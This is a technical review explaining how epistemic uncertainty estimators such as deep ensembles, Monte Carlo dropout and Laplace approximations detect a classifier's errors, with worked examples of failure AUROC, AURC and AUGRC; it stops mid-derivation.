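# Comparing epistemic uncertainty estimators for neural networks as failure detectors

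## What does it mean for an uncertainty score to detect failures?

An uncertainty estimator gives each of a neural network's predictions a score, which is higher for less trustworthy predictions. Epistemic uncertainty estimators try to measure the uncertainty that comes from the network's lack of knowledge rather than from noise in the data. The best known are deep ensembles (several networks that learn the same task from different random starts), Monte Carlo dropout (many runs of one network, each with a random subset of its units off), Laplace and other approximations to Bayesian inference over the network's weights, and evidential deep learning (a single network that outputs an estimate of its own uncertainty). Researchers use these scores for several purposes, such as choosing which data to label next. In safety work, the main use is failure detection, which means identifying wrong predictions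 so that a person or a backup system can take over on those inputs.

### From softmax output to failure detector

Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of $K$ classes. For an input $x$ the last layer computes $K$ real numbers, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

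The network predicts the class with the largest $p_k$. That largest value, the maximum softmax probability, is the obvious confidence score, and the network already computes it.

A network's softmax confidence can be read as its probability of being right only if the network is calibrated. Under the definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a network is calibrated if about 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee this. With two classes, the probability depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98, whether or not the network was trained on anything like the input.

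Training tends to widen that gap. The usual loss is $-\log p$ of the correct label, so once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, the loss can still fall if the confidence rises. Guo and colleagues saw this in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. While the network's probabilities were overfitting, its test error fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who cares about accuracy therefore has a good reason to keep training, even though the probabilities get worse. Later networks seem to have less of this problem. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that most models were only slightly overconfident on data like their training data, and became more overconfident as the data became less similar to it.

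How bad can it get far away? For one common family of networks there is a theorem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, considered ReLU networks, which set negative values to zero between layers and therefore compute a piecewise linear function. Take almost any input and multiply it by a growing factor. Sooner or later the input stays inside a single linear piece for good, where each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes share exactly the same linear function there, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit, and the maximum softmax probability tends to 1. (Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues point out.)

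Neural networks can assign high confidence to wrong predictions. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports the average maximum softmax probability over wrong predictions only, which was 86% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 80% on the ten-class photographs of CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. The digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

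Still, the same experiments showed that the score was useful. Wrong predictions had high confidence, but correct ones usually had even higher confidence. On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen error 93% of the time. Detecting errors depends on how the scores rank the predictions. Halving every confidence score would ruin the calibration but leave this ranking unchanged.

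A threshold turns a ranking into a decision. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) describe the combined system as a classifier paired with a confidence scoring function. The system releases a prediction if its confidence score reaches the threshold and filters it out otherwise. An uncertainty score works the same way with its sign reversed. The target is a binary failure label, which is 1 when the predicted class differs from the true class and 0 when they match.

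Suppose a network reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. A detector rejects the 100 predictions with the highest uncertainty scores, and 35 of the errors are among them. That leaves 15 errors in the 900 released predictions, an error rate of 1.7%, down from 5%. A score unrelated to the errors would catch about 5 of them and leave the rate at 5%, so the clinic would read 100 scans manually without making the remaining predictions more reliable. The 15 errors that the detector misses are silent failures, meaning that the user gets no warning about them. A stricter threshold would catch some of them but also reject more correct readings.

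### Aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty

A network's prediction may be doubtful in two different situations. The input may be ambiguous, such as a blurred handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 and that people also disagree about. Or the input may belong to a class the network never learned, as when a classifier trained only on apes and bears gets a sharp photograph of a meerkat, which people who know the animal could easily identify.

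The doubt about the digit is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and would remain even with more training data. The doubt about the meerkat is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Adding a meerkat class and labelled examples to the training data would supply that knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give an example of the difference in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about how a fair coin will land, but they can look up the word.

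The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to two notions of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what one is allowed to change. A sharper scan of the blurred digit might remove the uncertainty about its label, so Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat the distinction as relative to a fixed set of inputs, labels and candidate models.

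A single softmax output cannot show whether uncertainty comes from ambiguous data or from a lack of relevant data. A network might output (0.5, 0.5) because it trained on a thousand similar digits with evenly split labels, or because it trained on none. A second-order distribution, which is a distribution over the class-probability vectors that remain plausible, can represent this difference. Estimators usually approximate it with a handful of these vectors, one from each member of an ensemble or from each stochastic forward pass through one network.

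With $M$ members giving the vectors $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and their mean $\bar p$, the standard way to split the uncertainty uses Shannon entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

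Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, on the reasoning that each member has fixed weights, so any spread in its prediction must come from the data. The epistemic part $I$ is the total minus the aleatoric part. It equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much we would learn about which member to believe by seeing the true label. Researchers usually credit this decomposition to *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg et al., 2017).

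An example with two members and two classes is enough to show how it behaves. The entropies below use the natural logarithm, so they are in nats.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Mean | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |
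| (0.98, 0.02) | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |

When both members output (0.5, 0.5), the total and each member's own entropy are both $\log 2 = 0.693$, so the epistemic part is zero. We would hope to see this for the blurred digit. When one member is certain of the first class and the other is certain of the second, the average and the total are the same as before, but each member's own entropy is zero, so the total is all epistemic. Someone who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell these two cases apart.

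The third row is closer to what real ensembles produce. The members differ by 30 percentage points but prefer the same class, and the epistemic score is only 0.063.

Suppose both ensemble members output (0.98, 0.02) on an input whose true label is the second class. The total uncertainty is $-0.98\log 0.98 - 0.02\log 0.02 = 0.098$, and its epistemic part is zero. This is a silent failure, since the prediction is wrong but both scores are low. No formula applied to these two vectors can distinguish it from a correct prediction, because the members can produce the same outputs when they are right. A threshold low enough to reject this prediction would also reject those correct ones.

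The decomposition does not use the true label. All three quantities describe the spread of the model's own output, and in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object to reading a model's uncertainty as a measure of its accuracy. They add that with finite data the two parts are only estimates, possibly poor ones, of the uncertainty that more data would remove and the uncertainty that would remain. Even the second row is open to dispute. In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) note that a belief split between 0 and 1 has maximal epistemic uncertainty when measured by disagreement, but almost none when measured by the number of candidate models left.

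### Errors, unfamiliar inputs and missing knowledge

Much confusion in this field comes from conflating three claims: the prediction is wrong, the input is unlike the training data, and the model lacks knowledge. These are often true together, but each can be true without the other two. All three are true of the meerkat photograph, which a classifier that can only answer "ape" or "bear" must get wrong.

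A network can make errors on familiar inputs even when it has learned all it can about them. If the training set contains thousands of images like the blurred digit, half labelled 1 and half labelled 7, the best possible network outputs (0.5, 0.5) and is wrong half the time. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found something similar in ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, where many pictures contain objects from several classes. Networks were markedly more uncertain on those pictures than on the rest, even though all of them came from the training distribution. The uncertainty scores could barely separate these ambiguous pictures from pictures of classes outside ImageNet, with an AUROC of only around 0.6 (AUROC measures separation, and guessing scores 0.5).

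An out-of-distribution input, one from a source other than the training data, may not cause an error. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits may classify a printed 7 correctly. Jaeger and colleagues describe an ape-or-bear classifier that is given images of apes of a kind absent from its training set. If it predicts "ape", the outlier label is 1 but the failure label is 0, so a detector that rejects the image discards a correct prediction. If the image shows a meerkat or a house number, any prediction is wrong because the correct class is not among the options.

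A model can lack knowledge about an input and still guess its label correctly. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example in which inputs come from two regions and a hidden fair coin has been tossed once. Labels in the first region are random and independent of the coin, while every label in the second is the result of the toss. If all training data come from the first region, epistemic uncertainty in the second stays at 0.693 nats however much data is added, although one labelled example from the second region would remove it. A guess there still has a 50% chance of being correct. Epistemic uncertainty can also be high for rare inputs that are in-distribution. In a slightly noisier variant, the second region appears in the training distribution with a small probability $\eta$, and epistemic uncertainty there stays almost as high as before until the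 training set reaches a size of roughly $1/\eta$.

A low epistemic score is weak evidence that an input is familiar. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown an airplane. If the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs, the network can assign it to one of them with high confidence. More data on cats and dogs would shrink the epistemic uncertainty towards zero, but the network could still be shown an airplane. In their experiment, a classifier with a Bayesian last layer sorted images into airplanes, dogs and trucks, and it got worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs as the training set grew.

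A low score doesn't prove that a model has the relevant knowledge either. Young proves that in some training regimes the disagreement among ensemble members falls to zero even though the ensemble still lacks the same knowledge. The proof covers predictors whose training objective determines a single answer, which isn't true of an ordinary deep ensemble trained once on one dataset. The result is therefore more a warning about what disagreement measures than a forecast of how often ensembles fail.

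These differences affect which method looks best. Jaeger and colleagues object that most work on out-of-distribution detection states the goal of catching a classifier's failures but tests how well methods identify outliers. Such a test rewards a method for accepting familiar inputs even when the classifier gets them wrong. In medical imaging, for example, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that scores based on the network's internal features were better than confidence-based scores at spotting out-of-distribution images but worse at detecting failures.

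An uncertainty score meant to detect failures has to be tested against the model's actual errors. The maximum softmax probability already ranks errors fairly well with no extra training or computation, whereas an ensemble of five networks takes five times the training and five times the computation on every input. A comparison therefore needs to establish which estimators produce scores that track errors more closely than this baseline, and how much extra training and computation they require.

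## How is a failure detector measured?

Most published comparisons evaluate only how well uncertainty scores rank predictions, because the right threshold depends on the application. For example, a clinic with two spare radiologists can send more scans for human review than a clinic with none.

A small example shows how the common metrics work and where their results differ. A network makes ten predictions, which we rank from most to least confident. The fourth and tenth are wrong, and the rest are correct. The tenth is easy to catch because it has the lowest confidence, but the fourth has higher confidence than five correct predictions.

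### Failure AUROC and the false-alarm rate

Failure AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Two errors and eight correct predictions make 16 pairs. The error in place 10 is less confident than all eight correct predictions, and the error in place 4 is less confident than three of them. That makes 11 pairs in the right order out of 16, so the failure AUROC is 0.69. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one 0.5 on average. (The 93% that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported on CIFAR-10 is a failure AUROC.)

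Another common metric is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct predictions that the detector rejects, when it must catch a fixed share of errors, often 95%. In the example, the detector can catch one of the two errors without any false alarms by rejecting only the prediction in place 10. To catch both, it must reject everything from place 4 down, including five of the eight correct predictions, which gives a false-alarm rate of 62.5%.

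The meaning of "false-positive rate" depends on which class is treated as positive. Jaeger and colleagues treat correct predictions as positive, so their false-positive rate is the share of errors that the detector misses. If errors are the positive class, it is the share of correct predictions that the detector rejects.

### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of predictions the system keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among those predictions. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold is lowered to keep one more prediction at a time.

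| Predictions kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.200 |

The area under this curve, AURC, is the average of the bottom row. With $e_i = 1$ if the prediction in place $i$ is wrong and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k, \qquad R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

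which comes to 0.120 here. Lower is better. A perfect ordering would put the errors in places 9 and 10 and score 0.031. It can't reach zero, because at full coverage the system keeps the errors too. A random ordering has an expected risk of 0.2 at every coverage, so its expected AURC is 0.2.

Excess AURC is the actual AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ordering, here 0.1196 − 0.0311 = 0.0885. Normalised AURC divides this by the difference between the random and perfect values, giving 0.52, where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. The score in the example therefore achieves a little under half of the improvement that a perfect ordering would make over a random one. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) uses the normalised form and also a variant that replaces risk with regret, the part of the expected loss that the best possible predictor would have avoided.

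AURC values from different code may not match. The implementation by Jaeger and colleagues joins the points of the curve with straight lines and would give 0.110 for the same ten predictions. That difference shrinks on large test sets, but how the code handles tied scores can still matter. Jaeger and colleagues found that one older public implementation added noise by ordering tied predictions arbitrarily, and that another let the risk drop to zero at the end of the curve.

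### When the estimator changes the classifier

Failure AUROC is a fair test when every score under comparison comes from the same frozen network, because the errors are then the same for all of them. But many estimators change the network or its predictions. Training with dropout changes the weights, and averaging several predictions can change the chosen class. Each estimator is then tested on a different set of errors, and some sets are easier to detect than others.

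Suppose a developer retrains the network in the example with an extra loss term meant to improve its uncertainty score. The new network still gets places 4 and 10 wrong, and now also 8 and 9.

| Errors in places | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | Normalised AURC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 10 | 80% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.120 |
| 4, 8, 9, 10 | 60% | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.174 |

Failure AUROC rises from 0.69 to 0.88 because the network makes additional errors that are easy to detect, even though those errors make the system worse. Jaeger and colleagues make this argument with three hypothetical scoring methods that output identical confidences. The method that damages the classifier gets the best failure AUROC.

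To fix this, they recommend AURC, a joint metric that depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. AURC penalises every error, even one that the score ranks last, so the retrained network gets a worse AURC. Normalised AURC corrects for the base error rate and gets this case wrong again.

The correction is needed because a model with many errors has a high AURC even if its score separates right from wrong perfectly (*When should we trust the annotation?*, 2026). *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) likewise warns that AURC conflates accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimate. A low AURC may just reflect a better classifier. That is acceptable to a buyer choosing a system, but a researcher who wants to know whether ensemble disagreement carries information about errors needs both accuracy and a metric that measures only ranking.

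### The objection to AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, accept the case for a joint metric but argue that AURC is a bad one. Selective risk is the probability of an error given that the system has accepted the prediction. At one fixed threshold, this is what a patient wants to know about an accepted diagnosis. But AURC averages selective risk over all thresholds, and at low coverage the system accepts so few predictions that one confident error dominates the curve. With ten predictions, an error in the most confident one adds 0.293 to AURC, while an error in the least confident one adds 0.010.

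A system can have a better AURC than another despite lower accuracy and a worse ranking, as two more lists of ten predictions show. If the errors are in places 1 and 10, accuracy is 80%, failure AUROC is 0.50 and AURC is 0.303. If they are in places 4, 5 and 6, accuracy falls to 70% and failure AUROC to 0.43, but AURC improves to 0.259.

Traub and colleagues found a real case of this on CIFAR-10 when they compared Monte Carlo dropout with DeepGamblers, a method that trains the network to output a score for abstaining. DeepGamblers had better accuracy and failure AUROC, but dropout had better AURC. A few highly confident errors, out of 446, caused the reversal. The images behind them were ambiguous or mislabelled, so DeepGamblers' worse AURC was partly due to mistakes in the dataset.

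Their replacement uses generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones. It is the share of all inputs that end as silent failures at a given threshold. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, AUGRC, averages this share over all coverages, and for right-or-wrong errors it has a closed form:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

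For the original example this gives $0.3125 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.07$. Averaged over thresholds, 7% of all inputs would become silent failures, compared with 2% for a perfect ordering and 10% for a random one. (Averaging the ten thresholds directly gives 0.08, a difference that shrinks as the test set grows.) Moving an error up one place now worsens the score by the same amount anywhere in the list. AUGRC also always improves when accuracy or failure AUROC improves and the other stays fixed. It puts the pair above in the expected order, with 0.100 for the errors in places 1 and 10 and 0.165 for those in places 4, 5 and 6.

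Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets by both AURC and AUGRC, and the top three differed between the metrics on five of the six. The rankings were stable when they resampled the test images 500 times. However, some of the changes in rank reflect very small differences in score. On BREEDS, a benchmark built from ImageNet photographs, the averaged softmax probability from Monte Carlo dropout dropped from third place under AURC to seventh under AUGRC, but the AUGRC values from fourth to seventh place all lie between 0.00686 and 0.00689. Each value is also an average over only two training runs, and resampling test images doesn't measure how much a third run would have changed it.

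The extra weight that AURC gives confident errors comes from thresholds so strict that the system answers almost nothing. This weakens the safety argument for AURC, which is that a detector will miss confident errors. AUGRC gives those thresholds less influence but still averages over many that no one would use. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only part of the curve when an application rules out certain risks or coverages. In their usual right-or-wrong form, both metrics also treat all errors as equally serious. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same positions in their confidence rankings have the same AURC, even if one system's confident errors are far more serious.

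### Ranking and calibration

None of these metrics measures calibration. If the network in the example gave all ten predictions a confidence of 0.8, it would be perfectly calibrated on them, since eight are correct. Its failure AUROC would be 0.5, because equal confidences don't distinguish the two wrong predictions from the correct ones.

Applying a strictly increasing function to every score can correct calibration without changing failure AUROC, AURC or AUGRC, because it preserves the order of the scores. If the same function is applied to the threshold, the system rejects the same predictions. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) conclude in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that such rescaling does little for a system that abstains, and that real gains require a score that reorders the predictions.

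They also note that earlier studies disagreed about temperature scaling, the most common repair. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant $T$, which the developer fits on validation data. This preserves the order of the classes within each input, but failure detection depends on how different inputs rank against each other. With two classes, temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of inputs by maximum softmax probability, but with three or more it may not. For example, inputs with logits (4, 2, −9) and (4, 1, 1) have maximum softmax probabilities of 0.88 and 0.91 at $T=1$, but 0.73 and 0.69 at $T=2$.

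Rounding can also damage a ranking. Very confident predictions may all round to exactly 1, which makes it impossible to tell which is the most doubtful. Jaeger and colleagues found this even with ordinary 32-bit numbers. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the failure AUROC of a vision transformer's softmax score by 9%. They recommend 64-bit precision for the logits. Without it, an alternative estimator may appear better than the baseline only because rounding lowered the baseline's result.

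### How many errors does a test need?

A detection rate is calculated from the errors in the test set, which may be few even when the test set is large. A network with 99% accuracy makes about 10 errors on 1,000 inputs. If the detector catches 9 of them, the observed detection rate is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval (the Clopper-Pearson interval) runs from 55.5% to 99.7%. A detector with a true rate of 55.5% would still catch at least 9 of 10 errors in about one test out of 40, and a detector with a true rate of 99.7% would miss at least one of the 10 about as rarely.

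If the detector catches 90 out of 100 errors, the interval narrows to about 82% to 95%. Collecting 100 errors from this network takes roughly 10,000 labelled inputs, and a more accurate network would need more. AURC estimates are also unreliable on small test sets. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), which uses 917 images, reports AURC separately for each split of the data, partly because estimates from so few examples can be biased and noisy.

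Scarce data also limits what a developer can guarantee about a threshold. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained one network on CIFAR-10 and looked for thresholds at which an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted images, rather than the observed rate, was below 5%. The bounds had to hold simultaneously for all 315 combinations of five scores, 21 thresholds and three sample sizes. With 250 labelled images, two of the five scores had no threshold that qualified.

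For a single threshold fixed in advance, 59 accepted images with no errors are enough to certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. With the correction for 315 rules, the number rises to 171. With 1,000 labelled images, a threshold on softmax entropy qualified, and it accepted 85% of the test images with an error rate of 2.05%. A looser threshold might also have stayed within the 5% limit, but there were too few labelled images to certify it.

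### Thresholds after the data shift

A developer normally sets the threshold on validation data, for example at the point where 20% of predictions are rejected or where at most 5% of the accepted ones are wrong. This works with uncalibrated scores, but the validation data must resemble the inputs the system will receive later. Gogulapati's guarantee explicitly assumes that both come from the same population.

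A detector can miss its target error rate even if it works as well as before. The clinic's detector caught 35 of 50 errors in 1,000 scans and rejected 65 correct readings, which left an error rate of 1.7% among the released scans. Suppose the clinic gets a new scanner and the network now misreads 200 of 1,000 scans. At the same threshold, the detector still catches 70% of errors and rejects the same share of correct readings, so its failure AUROC need not change. It now releases 60 errors among about 805 predictions, an error rate of 7.5%, which is more than four times the earlier rate.

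The scores usually shift as well. If the network becomes more confident on the new scans, more errors pass the threshold. If its confidence drops everywhere, the released predictions may remain reliable, but the radiologists could receive half of the scans instead of a tenth. Both changes can occur without altering the order of the predictions, so a ranking metric may not detect them.

Jaeger and colleagues tested a method that chooses a threshold with a statistical guarantee on risk. On CIFAR-100, they set a limit of 15% errors among accepted images. The thresholds met this limit almost exactly on new images of the same kind. As the researchers corrupted the images more strongly, the guarantees began to fail, starting with those set at the lowest statistical confidence. A developer can therefore gain some margin by requiring more confidence at the start, but the method will then reject more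 predictions. The developer needs labelled examples from the new conditions to find out how much margin a particular shift requires.

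## How do ensembles, dropout and Bayesian approximations produce an uncertainty score?

Most epistemic estimators run several versions of a network on the same input and combine the resulting class-probability vectors into one score. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian approximations differ mainly in how they obtain the different versions. (Evidential networks need only one version, which outputs the parameters of a distribution over probability vectors in a single pass.)

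### Deep ensembles

A developer builds a deep ensemble by training the same architecture several times. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended five networks as a default. Each network starts from its own random weights and goes through the training examples in its own random order. The runs don't interact, so they can happen in parallel. The loss can be the usual $-\log p$ of the correct label. The original recipe also includes optional adversarial training, in which each network also trains on copies of the inputs shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

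The developer stores all $M$ sets of weights. At prediction time every network processes the input, and the ensemble outputs the average of their probability vectors, $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m$. In regression, where the target is a number, each network outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. With $\mu_*$ as the average of the means, the variance of the ensemble's prediction is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

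The first term is the average noise that the networks predict, and the second is their disagreement about the mean.

Networks with the same architecture and data disagree because the loss of a deep network has many minima, and different initial weights lead to different ones. The older way to get disagreement is the bootstrap, which trains each model on a random resample of the data. But a resample of $N$ examples, drawn with replacement from $N$, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse, so they trained every network on the full dataset.

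The disagreement in a deep ensemble comes from the randomness of training, so it does not directly measure how the predictions would change with a different sample of training data. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) investigated how much this omits by training several networks with different random seeds on each of several reweighted versions of a training set. They then split the total disagreement into a part from the reweighting and a part from the seeds. The seeds accounted for most of it across their deep learning tasks, which helps to explain why an ensemble that varies only the seed works in practice.

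Ensemble disagreement depends on the loss having many minima. If the loss has only one, five training runs all end at the same weights, and their disagreement is zero on every input, even if the training set had only ten examples.

### The posterior that Bayesian methods approximate

Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over the weights. A prior describes which weights are plausible before training, and the data turn it into a posterior. Ordinary training already uses most of the ingredients. Suppose the loss includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights:

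$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta) + \frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance $\gamma^2$ on each weight, and the posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$. Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$, which is equivalent to maximizing the posterior. The weights at this maximum are called the maximum a posteriori estimate, $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$.

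A standard network predicts with $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ alone. A Bayesian prediction averages the outputs of all possible weights, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x, D) = \int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

No one can compute this integral for a network with millions of weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from something close to the true posterior, but it requires a great deal of computation. The faster methods replace the posterior with a simpler distribution and usually average over 10 or 20 samples from it.

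### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation approximates the posterior over a network's weights with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) reviews the modern versions and introduces a software library for them.

Near its minimum, a smooth loss looks like a quadratic bowl. The gradient is zero there, so a second-order expansion leaves only the curvature, which the Hessian matrix of second derivatives describes. Since the posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}}$, a quadratic loss gives a Gaussian posterior:

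$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal{N}(\theta_{\text{MAP}},\Sigma),\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\nabla^2\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{MAP}})=\frac{1}{\gamma^2}I-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla^2\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta_{\text{MAP}})$$

A weight's variance is small if the loss rises steeply when the weight changes, because the data then determine its value well. If the loss stays flat, many values fit the data and the variance stays close to the prior's.

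Logistic regression with a single weight $w$ shows the whole calculation. The model is $p(y=1\mid x)=\sigma(wx)$, where $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$. Suppose the prior variance of $w$ is 10 and the training set has ten examples, all at $x=1$, nine labelled 1 and one labelled 0.

Training sets the derivative of the loss to zero, which gives $w/10 - 9 + 10\,\sigma(w) = 0$. The solution is $w=1.993$, and the model's probability at $x=1$ is 0.880. The curvature of the loss at this $w$ is $1/10 + 10\times 0.880\times 0.120 = 1.156$, so the variance of $w$ is $1/1.156 = 0.865$.

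For a new input, the logit $wx$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu=1.993x$ and variance $s^2=0.865x^2$. The average of $\sigma$ over a Gaussian has no closed form, but the probit approximation comes close:

$$p(y=1\mid x)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

| $x$ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.880 | 0.982 | 0.99995 | above 0.99999 |
| With Laplace | 0.848 | 0.931 | 0.962 | 0.967 |

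The Laplace step moves every probability towards 0.5. At $x=10$, ten times as far out as any training example, the trained model gives one class a probability of almost 1, while the Laplace version still gives the other class a 3% probability. Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence of ReLU networks tends to 1 far from the data, and the Laplace step addresses this problem.

However, the probability levels off at 0.968 in this direction instead of falling back to 0.5, because the mean and standard deviation of the logit both grow in proportion to $x$. The order of the inputs also stays the same, with the prediction at $x=10$ still the most confident, so failure detection doesn't improve.

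The order changes when an input differs from the training data in a way that involves weights the data did not constrain. Suppose we add a second feature $x_2$ that was zero in all ten examples. The data contain no information about its weight, which therefore has a trained value of 0 and keeps the prior variance of 10. We now hold the first feature at 1 and increase the second.

| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
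|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| With Laplace | 0.848 | 0.704 | 0.582 | 0.525 |

The trained model gives all four inputs the same confidence. With the Laplace approximation, the probability falls towards 0.5 as the input moves away from the data, so a detector could rank the unfamiliar inputs as more uncertain. A deep ensemble of this model would not allow this, because weight decay gives the loss a single minimum and all the members would end up with the same two weights.

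The Laplace version also becomes confident with more data. With 100 examples at $x=1$ in the same proportions, the variance of the first weight falls to 0.108, and at $x=10$ the probability is above 0.9999. The Gaussian covers uncertainty about the value of $w$, but not the possibility that the labels stop following a logistic curve outside the training range.

### Laplace in a large network

For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries, too many to store or invert. In deep networks it may also have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. Most implementations therefore replace the data term with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, which uses only first derivatives of the network's outputs and never has negative curvature.

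This matrix is just as large, so it needs further simplification. The simplest option keeps only the diagonal, which treats all weights as independent. The Kronecker-factored version, KFAC, keeps the dependence between weights in the same layer and ignores the dependence between layers. It approximates each layer's block of the curvature matrix as the Kronecker product of two small matrices, $A\otimes G$, where $A$ averages the products of the layer's inputs and $G$ averages the products of the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full block has about 69 billion entries, while the two factors together have about 524,000. Daxberger and colleagues found that diagonal versions performed significantly worse than KFAC.

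Applying Laplace to only the last layer and leaving all other weights at their trained values also saves computation. This is the default in their library, and for a network that is already trained, it typically performed better than a Gaussian over all the weights. But the last layer receives only the features computed by the layers below, so if an unfamiliar image produces the same features as a familiar one, both get the same score.

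Predictions usually come from a linearised network. Around the trained weights, the logits change approximately in proportion to the weights:

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}(x)+J(x)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}})$$

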